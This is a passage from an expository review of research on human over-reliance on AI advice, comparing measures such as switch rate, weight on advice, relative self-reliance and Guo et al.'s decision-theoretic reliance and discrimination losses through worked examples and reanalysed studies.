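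They describe the result as a loss of agency or initiative. The older name for these mistakes is omission errors. The usual measure of over-reliance, how often people accept wrong advice, misses them because the software gave no advice about these terms. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) make a broader complaint about research on medical AI. They argue that most experiments reduce a clinician's work to accepting or rejecting an output, and so leave out the parts of the job that the AI does not do. Their examples mostly concern benefits that such experiments overlook, such as a wrong diagnosis that prompts a useful test, but the clinical annotations show that harm can go unnoticed in the same way.

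### A sensible saving of effort?

Finding fewer of the remaining terms was not necessarily a mistake, because users with suggestions ended up with slightly more correct annotations overall. Judging roughly by the medians, users with suggestions found about 17 fewer terms than users without, out of about 110 that the software left out, but users without suggestions overlooked about 11% of the terms that the software would have filled in correctly, or around 30 terms. Somebody who only wanted the most complete set of annotations would have been right to use the suggestions, even if that meant searching less afterwards. An annotator might also reasonably read a page more quickly when three quarters of its terms are already marked.

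Two findings count against this description. First, the suggestions saved little effort. Users were about 30% faster on terms where both box and label were right. When the label was wrong, they took five seconds longer than people starting from scratch, and they spent another five seconds on each box that should not have been there. On terms without suggestions, they worked at about the same speed as before.

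Second, the users did not know they were making a trade. In the survey afterwards, all of them said the suggestions had made it easier to mark the remaining terms. One wrote, "I made sure to double check if there were parts that were not annotated." That person marked 63% of such terms in the first stage and 37% in the second. Another, who reported having more mental energy for the unmarked text, went from 63% to 62%. These answers may have been honest, since a task can feel easier while a person does less of it. But users who didn't notice they were marking fewer terms couldn't judge whether the trade was worth making, so if it was, that was by luck.

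It is harder to say whether the users over-trusted the software. One user, who dropped from 71% to 56%, described the marked sections as "fairly comprehensive". That belief fits the definition of over-trust because it went beyond the evidence. The software had left out about a quarter of the terms, and users could have seen this in the practice passages. We don't know what the other users believed, because the researchers did not ask how complete they thought the boxes were.

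Attention could explain the missed terms without any false belief about the software. Screen recordings showed that some fast users dealt with all the boxes first and then went back to scan the rest of the page. By then they had already been through the note once, looking at the places the software had picked out. Alberdi and colleagues proposed something similar for mammogram readers. A person who knew that the software misses a quarter of the terms could still find fewer of them this way.

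The use of the data determines which outcome matters more. The suggestions probably help a doctor who wants a searchable patient history. They may do harm when the data is used to train new software, because a new version has the most to learn from the terms the old software missed. Levy and colleagues therefore recommend caution with ready-made annotations but see little risk in lists of labels. They also propose two ideas, which they did not test. One is to have one person annotate without suggestions and a second person add whatever the software found. The other is to plant known errors and tell users when they accept one.

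The study has obvious weaknesses. Its groups had three to seven people, and most participants were still students. No patient depended on the result, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Levy and colleagues also warn against applying the results to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an image shows cancer. Unlike a list of ten labels out of 400,000, a single diagnosis doesn't remind users that there may be a better answer elsewhere. Larger experiments with clinicians have studied yes-or-no decisions. But the second stage improves on most studies of this size by comparing people with their own earlier work as well as with strangers.

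### Later annotation studies

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found signs of the feedback loop that worried Levy and colleagues. In their study, 410 crowd workers labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. When workers didn't see suggestions from the language model GPT-4, majorities chose 40% of the labels it had proposed for a set of New York conversations. When workers saw the suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them.

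Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the workers' labels, as a developer might. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.47 against labels they chose unaided and 0.79 against labels they chose after seeing its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same both times. Occurrences of one theme, that people based their decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, which is enough to change what a researcher would conclude about the community. The task has no agreed right answers, so these changes are not all errors, and some workers may have found GPT-4's reading persuasive. A developer would still be wrong to treat the second score as independent confirmation.

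Schroeder and colleagues ask whether experts would resist automated suggestions better than crowd workers. The clinicians did reject most wrong labels. Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, report a similar result for five trained annotators who labeled words in Brazilian television news with the kind of scene each word evokes, such as buying or moving. The annotators produced 24% more annotations per document when they started from a language model's suggestions than when they started from nothing. They accepted fewer than 7% of the suggestions unchanged and deleted about 20%.

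These annotators clearly did not accept the suggestions unchecked. But the suggestions filled in only about a third of the required elements, so nearly all of them visibly needed repair. All five annotators also co-wrote the paper and knew its research question. Belcavello and colleagues counted the annotations people added to the model's output, about 17 per document, but did not measure what share of the model's omissions these covered. Their annotators could have produced more overall and still overlooked much of what the model had missed, as the clinicians did.

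## How reliance is measured, and what each measure leaves out

Levy and colleagues counted how often annotators accepted wrong labels, while Bansal and colleagues compared the accuracy of groups who saw different screens. Other researchers count how often people agree with an AI, or ask them how much they trust it. These measures can give very different impressions of the same behaviour.

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions. For each one she gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Her first answer is right on 70 questions, and the AI's is right on 80. She keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, and sometimes switches when it disagrees.

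| | Questions | Switches to the AI's answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 56 | – | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 6 | – | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 81 |

### Agreement and switching

The crudest measure is the *agreement rate*:

Agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all questions = 87 ÷ 100 = 87%

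The participant's 87% rate of agreement with the AI is higher than the AI's accuracy, so at least seven of her final answers must repeat its mistakes. The rate is otherwise a poor measure of reliance. On 62 of the 87 questions where they agreed, her first answer already matched the AI's, and she would have given the same final answer without its advice. An expert who never looked at the advice could also reach 87% by being right and wrong on most of the same questions as the AI.

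An experimenter who lacks first answers can still estimate the AI's influence by having a second, similar group work without the AI. If that group matches the AI's answers 62% of the time, the advice accounts for about 25 of the 87 points. The experimenter can't tell from this group average who relied on the AI, or on which questions.

The *switch rate* uses her first answers and counts only the questions on which she and the AI disagreed:

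Switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements = 25 ÷ 38 = 66%

This measure leaves out cases where the person and the AI initially agree, because those cases contain no information about reliance. If both answer "yes", the person's final answer will be "yes" whether she is certain, would have followed any advice, or is ignoring the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases from its analysis for this reason.

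The switch rate counts good and bad switches alike. If her 25 switches had included all 24 questions on which only the AI was right, her final score would have been 93. If they had included all 14 on which only she was right, it would have been 67. The rate also doesn't show whether she switched because she was persuaded or because she deferred to the AI.

### Weight on advice

When the answer is an amount, such as a price or a dose, researchers use the measure from the judge-advisor experiments:

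Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The person in the earlier example, who moved her estimate from 400 km to 470 km after hearing 600 km, gave the advice a weight of 70 ÷ 200, or 0.35. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

This measure also fails when a person's first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. Someone who first estimated 400 km, was advised 402 and settled on 410 would have a weight of 5. A mean weight can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could come from people who all went halfway or from a group in which half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

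The weight also doesn't show whether the advice was good. Moving an estimate from 400 to 470 km improves it if the true distance is 650 km and worsens it if the true distance is 390 km.

### Wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected

Researchers need to know the right answers to separate good switches from bad ones. They normally do in an experiment, but an employer who wanted the same figures might have to plant errors. Some advice can't be marked right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's answer may be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and a person may keep some of it and rewrite the rest.

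Researchers calculate the *acceptance of wrong advice* in different ways, even when the questions have clear right answers. The AI in the example was wrong on 20 questions, and the person finished with its wrong answer on 13 of them, or 65%. But she had given six of those answers herself before seeing any advice. Leaving out those six questions gives 7 out of 14, or 50%. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) uses this second calculation. The formula for over-reliance in Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same 7 by all 38 questions on which she and the AI initially disagreed, which gives 18%.

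The rate of *rejection of right advice* also depends on the denominator. She ended up with a wrong answer on six questions where the AI was right. Those six are 7.5% of the AI's 80 right answers, 25% of the 24 right answers it gave when her first answer was wrong, and 16% of all disagreements.

A hospital that wants to know how many of an AI's mistakes reach patients needs the 65% figure, because a patient is harmed either way. The 50% is closer to a measure of reliance, since it counts only cases in which she had the right answer and gave it up. The 18% is harder to interpret because it depends on both the AI's accuracy and her behaviour. If the AI improved, fewer disagreements would involve a wrong recommendation, so the figure would fall even if she was as easy to mislead as before.

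Researchers have not settled on one approach. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten take the traditional view. Another ten take an "appropriateness" view, which excludes cases where the person initially agreed with the AI. The other two take a "dominance" view, which classifies every case by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental. The example's 100 questions are labeled differently under each view.

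| What happened | Questions | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Switched to right advice | 18 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Rejected right advice | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Switched to wrong advice | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
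| Rejected wrong advice | 7 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Both wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Under the traditional view, 13 cases count as over-reliance. Under the dominance view, 25 do, including the 18 switches that corrected her mistakes. Two papers could therefore report very different amounts of over-reliance for the same behaviour, so readers have to check the formula each paper uses before comparing them.

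Researchers reported over-reliance in 13 of the 22 experiments, but under-reliance in only eight. An interface that made people suspicious of all advice would reduce how often they accepted wrong advice, so researchers comparing designs would consider it a success unless they also counted the correct advice that people rejected.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed reporting two rates together. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to right advice. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who starts out right resists wrong advice.

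Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right = 18 ÷ 24 = 75%

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right = 7 ÷ 14 = 50%

A perfect score would be 100% on both. Each rate is 100% minus one of the narrower error rates above, so someone who rejects 25% of the right advice accepts the other 75%. The main advantage of reporting the two together is that readers can see whether a gain in one came with a loss in the other. Later experiments have adopted the pair, including *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024).

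*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why one rate is not enough. Explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only showed which features mattered, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Together, the results suggest that examples mainly made people more willing to switch, though the first result alone would have been a reason to recommend them.

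The two rates still leave out the six questions on which the person and the AI were both wrong, although a person who checked the AI's answer carefully might have caught some of those errors. If a question has more than two possible answers, a person can also switch from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer. This is reliance, but neither rate includes it.

It is also hard to say what scores a person should achieve. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can detect errors that follow no pattern, so scoring 100% on both measures is usually impossible. They define reliance as appropriate whenever it leads to complementary performance. By that test, the person in the example relied appropriately because 81 is more than 80, even though she gave up half of the right answers that the AI disputed. With one more mistake, she would have failed the test. A fairer standard, proposed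 in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), would be what a rational person could have achieved with the same information.

### Measuring discrimination

Subtracting one switching rate from the other gives a simple measure of discrimination:

Discrimination = switches to right advice (%) − switches to wrong advice (%) = 75 − 50 = 25 points

Someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would switch about equally often to right and wrong advice, so the gap would be near zero. It would also be zero for someone who always switched or never did. Someone who could always tell when the AI was right would have a gap of 100 points. The gap equals the sum of Schemmer and colleagues' two rates, minus 100 points.

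In the example, discrimination added about four right answers. If the person had switched on the same 66% of disagreements but chosen them at random, she could have expected about 77 right answers instead of 81. She could have made that gain without learning anything about the AI. People are often surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, so simply keeping the answers she felt sure of could have produced the same gain.

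Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment looks different when measured this way. They asked 199 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half. When the AI gave no explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, and the researchers concluded that people were largely able to recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice only 30% of the time, so they seem to have resisted wrong advice because they seldom switched at all.

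A second group also saw the words that had influenced the AI most. These people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, a gap of about eight points, compared with about one and a half in the first group. The increase in switches to right advice was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the change for wrong advice was not significant. The advice raised accuracy by 2.5 points in the second group and lowered it by 1.6 in the first, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that the explanations helped people a little in telling right advice from wrong.

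A single score for appropriate reliance may not show whether people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no measurable improvement in that ability. In the worked example, someone who copied every answer would make the right choice on 80% of questions without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

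### A switching experiment

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, collected the data needed for this comparison. Their 283 participants each read the records of 15 students at a Portuguese university, including grades, family background and unpaid fees, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final prediction. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had most influenced it, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or written text.

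Participants' initial answers were right 65.5% of the time and their final answers 72.3%, close to the AI's 73%. They changed their answer 43% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, but only 0.68% of the time when it agreed.

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% | 14 points |
| Text explanation, new to AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
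| Text explanation, experienced with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| Bar chart, experienced with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |

Newcomers to AI who were given text explanations switched to the AI's advice about three times in four, whether or not it was right. Experienced users switched less often, but the advice they switched to was more often right. Counting only switches to right advice would have made newcomers seem to use the explanations better.

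Experience did not help with the bar charts. Experienced users switched to wrong advice slightly more often than to right advice, so it is doubtful that they were better judges of AI in general. The researchers did not test these breakdowns for significance, and the AI was wrong on only four cases, so a gap of a few points in either direction may be due to chance. They also did not assign experience, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

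The newcomers were weak at telling right advice from wrong, but this may have had little effect on their final accuracy. With the text explanations, both groups ended at about 72% accuracy, according to a rough calculation that assumes they both started from the study's average. The newcomers accepted more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the AI was more accurate than they were. Spillner and colleagues call every switch to wrong advice "overtrust", but switching rates alone can't establish what participants believed about the AI.

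Participants in the experiment also took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option inside one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. In all of those cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. So agreement can affect how carefully people check an answer, but counting how often they switch answers doesn't measure this effect.

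### How a first answer changes behaviour

Spillner and colleagues distinguish *one-step* designs, which show the AI's suggestion immediately, from *two-step* designs, which ask for a first answer before showing it. The switch rate and every measure that excludes initial agreements require a two-step design. But asking for a first answer may change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

Three experiments had people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues found that people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI. Green and Chen found that answering first improved the joint performance of people and AI. Buçinca and colleagues tested it as one of three methods for making people think harder. They found that these methods reduced how often people accepted wrong advice more than explanations did, although participants liked them less.

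One possible reason is that people become attached to an answer they have worked out themselves. Spillner and colleagues found that each doubling of the time people spent on a first choice was associated with 18% lower odds of switching. This is only a correlation, since they did not control how long anyone took. They also point out that attachment could lead people to reject right advice as well as wrong, so a two-step design may make people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice.

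The switch rate from a two-step experiment, in which people choose before seeing the software's answer, may underestimate how readily people follow software that shows its answer first. One-step experiments are closer to the way many people use such software, but they can measure influence only by comparing groups. Running both designs on the same task would show how much making a first choice matters. Spillner and colleagues had another 150 people do the one-step version, but left them out of this analysis because it required first choices.

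First answers can also become less independent of the AI over the course of an experiment. In von Felten and colleagues' study, 46 participants decided whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. In one condition, the researchers biased the AI towards dengue by training it on data with too many dengue cases. They noticed that repeated use of an AI could affect people's answers to later cases even before they saw its advice, so they analysed how first answers changed from trial to trial.

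A participant who has picked up the AI's bias may give "dengue" as her first answer. The usual measures then exclude the case, because her answer already matched the AI's. The more of the AI's pattern she has picked up, the less reliance these measures detect. A group that had never worked with the AI would be a better baseline than her own first answers.

### Why questionnaires cannot replace behaviour

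Asking people how far they trust an AI is much easier than recording two answers to every question, but their replies are only a rough guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported relying on the AI more also followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

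A questionnaire can also miss a change in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people adopted from 30% to 39%, but average trust in the AI, rated on a seven-point scale, was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

Stated preferences can be an even poorer guide to reliance. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a study with Andreas Kappes at City, University of London, reports two experiments with 138 and 578 people. In each round of an investment game with real rewards, participants chose how much to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and then made a final choice. They also rated which kind of adviser they preferred, from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer humans).

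The average rating in the first experiment was 56.78, a slight but statistically significant preference for humans. Yet people gave about the same weight to advice from either source. The mean weight was 0.43, so someone who first invested $100 and received advice to invest $200 would typically settle on about $143. The second experiment replicated these results. In a later summary of the work, Musso (2024) concludes that preferring an adviser and using its advice are independent.

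That conclusion is a little too strong, because people with strong preferences made more use of the adviser they preferred. But a preference compares two advisers, and each participant had only one. Someone who would rather talk to a person may still think an AI's suggestion is worth considering. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their stated preference between advisers.

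*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found in three experiments with 1,176 people that participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. When they could choose their adviser, however, most picked the professional. A bank that relied on a survey of preferences would have underestimated how much the AI would influence its customers.

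Questions about trust work better when researchers ask them repeatedly and close to the decision. Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose 30 cases each with a simulated AI. After each case, the doctors learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

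These ratings clearly tracked behaviour, but doctors with high trust still turned down about three quarters of the misdiagnoses, which nobody could have worked out from the ratings alone. Behaviour can't replace the ratings either. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of inferring people's trust from their recorded interactions alone, and none could accurately identify when it was high or low.

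## How much reliance would be rational

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 60 of them, so the person is right in the other 40. If she cannot tell which cases the AI has right, she should follow it every time. She will get 60 right, and no other policy has a higher expected score.

An AI that is right 60% of the time may seem to deserve agreement only 60% of the time. But she would have to pick those cases blindly. Following the AI in 60 random cases would give her about 36 right answers, and keeping her own answer in the other 40 would give her about 16, for a total of 52. If she follows the AI in a random share *r* of the cases,

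Expected score = 60*r* + 40(1 − *r*) = 40 + 20*r*

The score rises with every increase in *r*, so she does best when *r* is 1.

This policy scores badly on the usual measures. She accepts all 40 of the AI's wrong recommendations, so her rate of accepting wrong advice is 100%. She also agrees with the AI far more often than it is right. Neither figure shows that she made a mistake, since she could not have avoided the AI's errors without making more of her own.

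Fok and Weld illustrate the problem with measures that judge reliance by its outcome by imagining two loan applications with identical details. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. These measures count following the AI as appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, although no lender could have told them apart.

Not everyone accepts this argument. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. They grant that people may get better results by accepting everything a more accurate system suggests, but they call this mere compliance, not appropriate reliance. They have a point, because a hospital that employs a doctor to catch an AI's errors gets nothing for its money if she signs every report. But if she has no way to catch them, the fault lies with the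 hospital's arrangement, and she would only do more harm by overruling the AI at random.

To beat 60, she needs some information about individual cases. Fok and Weld's examples include a photographer who usually leaves the exposure to the camera but overrides it in snow, where she knows it errs. Someone who knows that an AI rarely gives false alarms could accept all its positive results and check only the negative ones. How much a person should rely on an AI therefore depends on what she can see in each case and what she knows about the AI.

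### Two ways to lose points

Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman turned this idea into a method for analysing experiments in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). They had noticed that when people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, researchers who use outcome-graded measures often blame over-reliance, even though these people seem to have relied on the AI too little.

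The framework compares a real person with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and then picks one of the two answers. She knows how often each tends to be right given everything she can see, which the framework calls the *signal*. It has these parts:

| Quantity | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level, γ | How often someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own | Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that the two differ) |
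| Rational baseline, R₀ | The better of two fixed policies: always follow the AI, or never follow it | max(average score of the AI's answers, average score of the person's answers) |
| Rational benchmark, R | The best expected score from choosing case by case | average over signals of max(expected score of the AI's answer, expected score of the person's answer) |
| Mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ | The best expected score for someone who must follow the AI as often as the real person did | highest expected score among policies with reliance level γ |
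| Actual performance, B | The real person's average score | average score of her final answers |
| Reliance loss | The cost of following the AI too often or too seldom | (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀) |
| Discrimination loss | The cost of following it in the wrong cases | (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) |

The reliance level is the same as the switch rate. In this framework, over-reliance is a reliance level above that of the rational decision-maker, and under-reliance is a level below it. The difference R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case, so dividing each loss by it gives the loss as a share of that possible gain.

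Suppose that in each of the 100 disagreements above, the AI displays its confidence as either high or low.

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI right | Person right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 45 | 15 | Follow the AI |
| Low | 40 | 15 | 25 | Keep her own answer |

Always following the AI still scores 60, which is the baseline. The rational decision-maker follows the AI when its confidence is high and keeps the human answer when it is low. She scores 70, with 45 from following the AI and 25 from keeping the human answer, and her reliance level is 60%. Even she accepts 15 wrong recommendations and rejects 15 right ones, because the confidence score is only a rough guide.

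A real person might follow the AI in 50 of the high-confidence cases and 20 of the low-confidence ones, choosing no better than chance within each group. In the high-confidence group, she can expect 37.5 right answers from following the AI and 2.5 from overruling it. In the low-confidence group, she can expect 7.5 from following it and 12.5 from overruling it. Her expected total is 60, the same as if she had followed the AI in every case.

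Her reliance level is 70%, which is ten percentage points too high. If she followed the AI in exactly 70 cases, the best choice would be all 60 high-confidence cases and ten low-confidence ones, which would score 45 + 3.75 + 18.75 = 67.5. She therefore loses 2.5 points (70 − 67.5) by following the AI too often and 7.5 points (67.5 − 60) by following it in the wrong cases. Ten points were available, so her reliance loss is 25% and her discrimination loss is 75%.

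Although this person over-relies on the AI, telling her to trust it less could easily make things worse. She follows it mostly in high-confidence cases, where it is usually right. If she stopped following it in ten of those 70 cases, chosen at random from all the cases where she follows it, her expected score would fall from 60 to about 57. She would gain the 2.5 points only if all ten came from the low-confidence group, and she lacks the skill to pick them out.

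A reliance level of 70% is not enough to show whether she followed the AI too much, because that also depends on what she could see. Without the confidence display, the rational policy is to follow the AI in all 100 cases, so 70% would be under-reliance, whereas with the display it is over-reliance.

The score can also weight some mistakes more heavily than others. Suppose that in all 100 cases the AI detects no tumour while the doctor suspects one, and that missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy. If she followed the AI, she would miss 40 tumours, which would do as much harm as 400 unnecessary biopsies. If she followed her own judgment, she would order 60 unnecessary biopsies. The rational reliance level is now zero, although the AI is still right more often than she is.

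Guo et al. (2024) measure the losses in points rather than in distance from the ideal reliance level, because a person can be far from that level without losing any points. If she and the AI are about equally likely to be right in every case, she will score about the same whether she follows it always, never or half the time.

### The law school questions

Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations failed to improve accuracy because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo et al. (2024) tested this with that study's LSAT data. People in every group followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would. But the mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark, so following the AI less often, in the right cases, would have gained them little. Most of their loss came from poor discrimination.

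People also beat the rational baseline in every group, which matches the original finding of complementary performance. The reanalysis also showed that they captured only a small part of the possible gain over that baseline. None of the explanations significantly reduced either loss.

These results imply that people need help telling which questions they should follow the AI on. Telling them how accurate it is in general, or warning them about its mistakes, would be more suitable if the main problem were that they relied on it too much overall. Guo et al. suggest explaining how the AI's recommendations relate to the right answers. Popular methods such as LIME, which Bansal and colleagues used for the review tasks, describe only what influenced the AI.

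The small reliance loss doesn't rule out over-trust. Someone who trusts the AI too much on half the questions and too little on the other half may have a perfect reliance level overall, and all her mistakes will then appear as discrimination loss. But the reanalysis is evidence against the simpler account that explanations kept scores down by making people generally less cautious.

These participants gave no first answers, so the reanalysis had to treat the human answer as a draw from the answers people gave to each question. This may work well for averages, but not for individuals.

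### The hotel reviews

The same method gives a very different result for an earlier experiment, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Crowd workers judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowd workers had written the fakes. A simple statistical model was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each group had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

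| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Unaided people did about as well as chance, and even the best group scored more than 12 points below the AI. Lai and Tan use "trust" to mean the rate at which people gave the same answer as the AI, which earlier sections called agreement. This rate was 78.7% with the heatmap and 73.4% with a heatmap that highlighted random words. Even the rate with random highlighting was significantly higher than with no heatmap.

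Every group would have done better by always following the AI, so a warning about over-reliance would not fit these results, even though meaningless highlighting made people agree with the AI more. Guo et al. (2024) found that always following the AI also beat the mis-reliant benchmark, which is the score people would have achieved by overruling the AI just as often but in the best possible cases. This was true in every group that saw the AI's answers, which means that these people overruled the AI too often, regardless of how well they chose the cases.

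A rough calculation for the heatmap group shows how this can happen. The AI was wrong on 13 of every 100 reviews. People's own judgments were close to chance, so they would have disagreed with it on only six or seven of those 13. They overruled it on about 21 reviews. Even if those included all six or seven, the other 14 or 15 would have replaced right answers with wrong ones, and the group would have scored about 79. It actually scored 72.5. Overruling the AI on 21 reviews at random would have given about 71, so people were only slightly better than chance at choosing which reviews to overrule.

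The rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, because the human answers were so poor that they added little to the AI's. Guo et al. conclude that the experiment was badly suited to studying complementary performance. The experiment does show that the rate at which people accept wrong advice can be misleading when it is the only measure. The random heatmap gave people a bad reason to agree with the AI, but they did need to agree with it more often.

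The group that saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as the heatmap group but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo et al. think the accuracy figure probably helped people see where the AI was better than they were. This is doubtful, because a single figure for all reviews can't show which ones the AI got wrong. Lai and Tan had found that people followed right answers significantly more often than wrong ones in only two of five groups, the one that saw the accuracy figure and the one that saw random highlighting. Random highlighting can't have shown anyone where the AI was wrong, so chance may explain both results.

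A third reanalysis covers a study by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and the other saw it from the start. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI.

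### Could participants have known?

The rational decision-maker knows how often the AI and the person are right for every signal, but real participants seldom do. In the hotel experiment, only one group learned that the AI was 87% accurate, and nobody told participants that people like them were right about half the time. A participant who overruled the AI may have made a sensible guess from what little she knew.

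Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame participants for a poor decision only if the participants received enough information to work out a better one. They checked 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. The criterion applied to 39 of these, and in all 39 the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as over-reliance. But participants in at least one group received enough information in only ten of the 39.

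Hullman and colleagues' main example is an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants see the details of a flight, an AI's prediction of whether it will be late, and a percentage described as the model's confidence. They know that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are late or whether the confidence figure takes account of which answer the AI gave. The study's researchers find that explanations make people follow more wrong predictions, and conclude that explanations promote over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues object that even a perfectly rational participant could not have identified the best choice, so the study has no standard for calling anyone's reliance excessive.

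Participants can learn from feedback, but slowly. Suppose that when an AI and a user disagree, the AI is right 60% of the time and the user is right the rest, and she is told the answer each time. After five disagreements, there is a 32% chance that she will have been right more often than the AI. With no other information, she could then reasonably prefer her own judgment, but the benchmark would record this as under-reliance. Hullman and colleagues recommend that experimenters either run many trials or give people a sample of past cases with the answers.

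Over-reliance, in the sense used here, is judged by comparing a person with a rational person who has the *same* information. Loss against the benchmark can therefore measure it only if the benchmark uses no more than the participant knew. Otherwise, the loss includes the value of facts that nobody told her. The loss is still useful to designers, because a large one means that better information about the AI could help, even if no participant reasoned badly.

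Hullman and colleagues also divide a person's possible errors into finer categories than the two losses. She may misunderstand the task or start with wrong beliefs about how often something happens. She may misread the display or miss part of it. She may read it correctly but draw the wrong conclusion, or reach the right conclusion but make a choice that doesn't fit it, perhaps because she is tired. A doctor who never noticed the confidence score and one who noticed it but believed the AI anyway could have the same discrimination loss, though only the second might have over-trusted the AI.

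Guo et al. (2024) acknowledge a similar limit. Discrimination loss can come from misjudging how likely the AI is to be right or how likely one is to be right oneself. Someone who judges the AI accurately but underrates her own knowledge will follow it in the wrong cases, and the framework can't distinguish her from someone who overrates the AI.

### Problems with estimating the benchmark

Even a researcher with all the data doesn't know the true chance that the AI is right in a particular case. Researchers usually estimate it as the share of similar cases in which the AI was right. But if every case is a different text or scan, there may be no similar cases, which leaves only one outcome for each. A benchmark calculated from those outcomes in effect assumes that the decision-maker knew them in advance.

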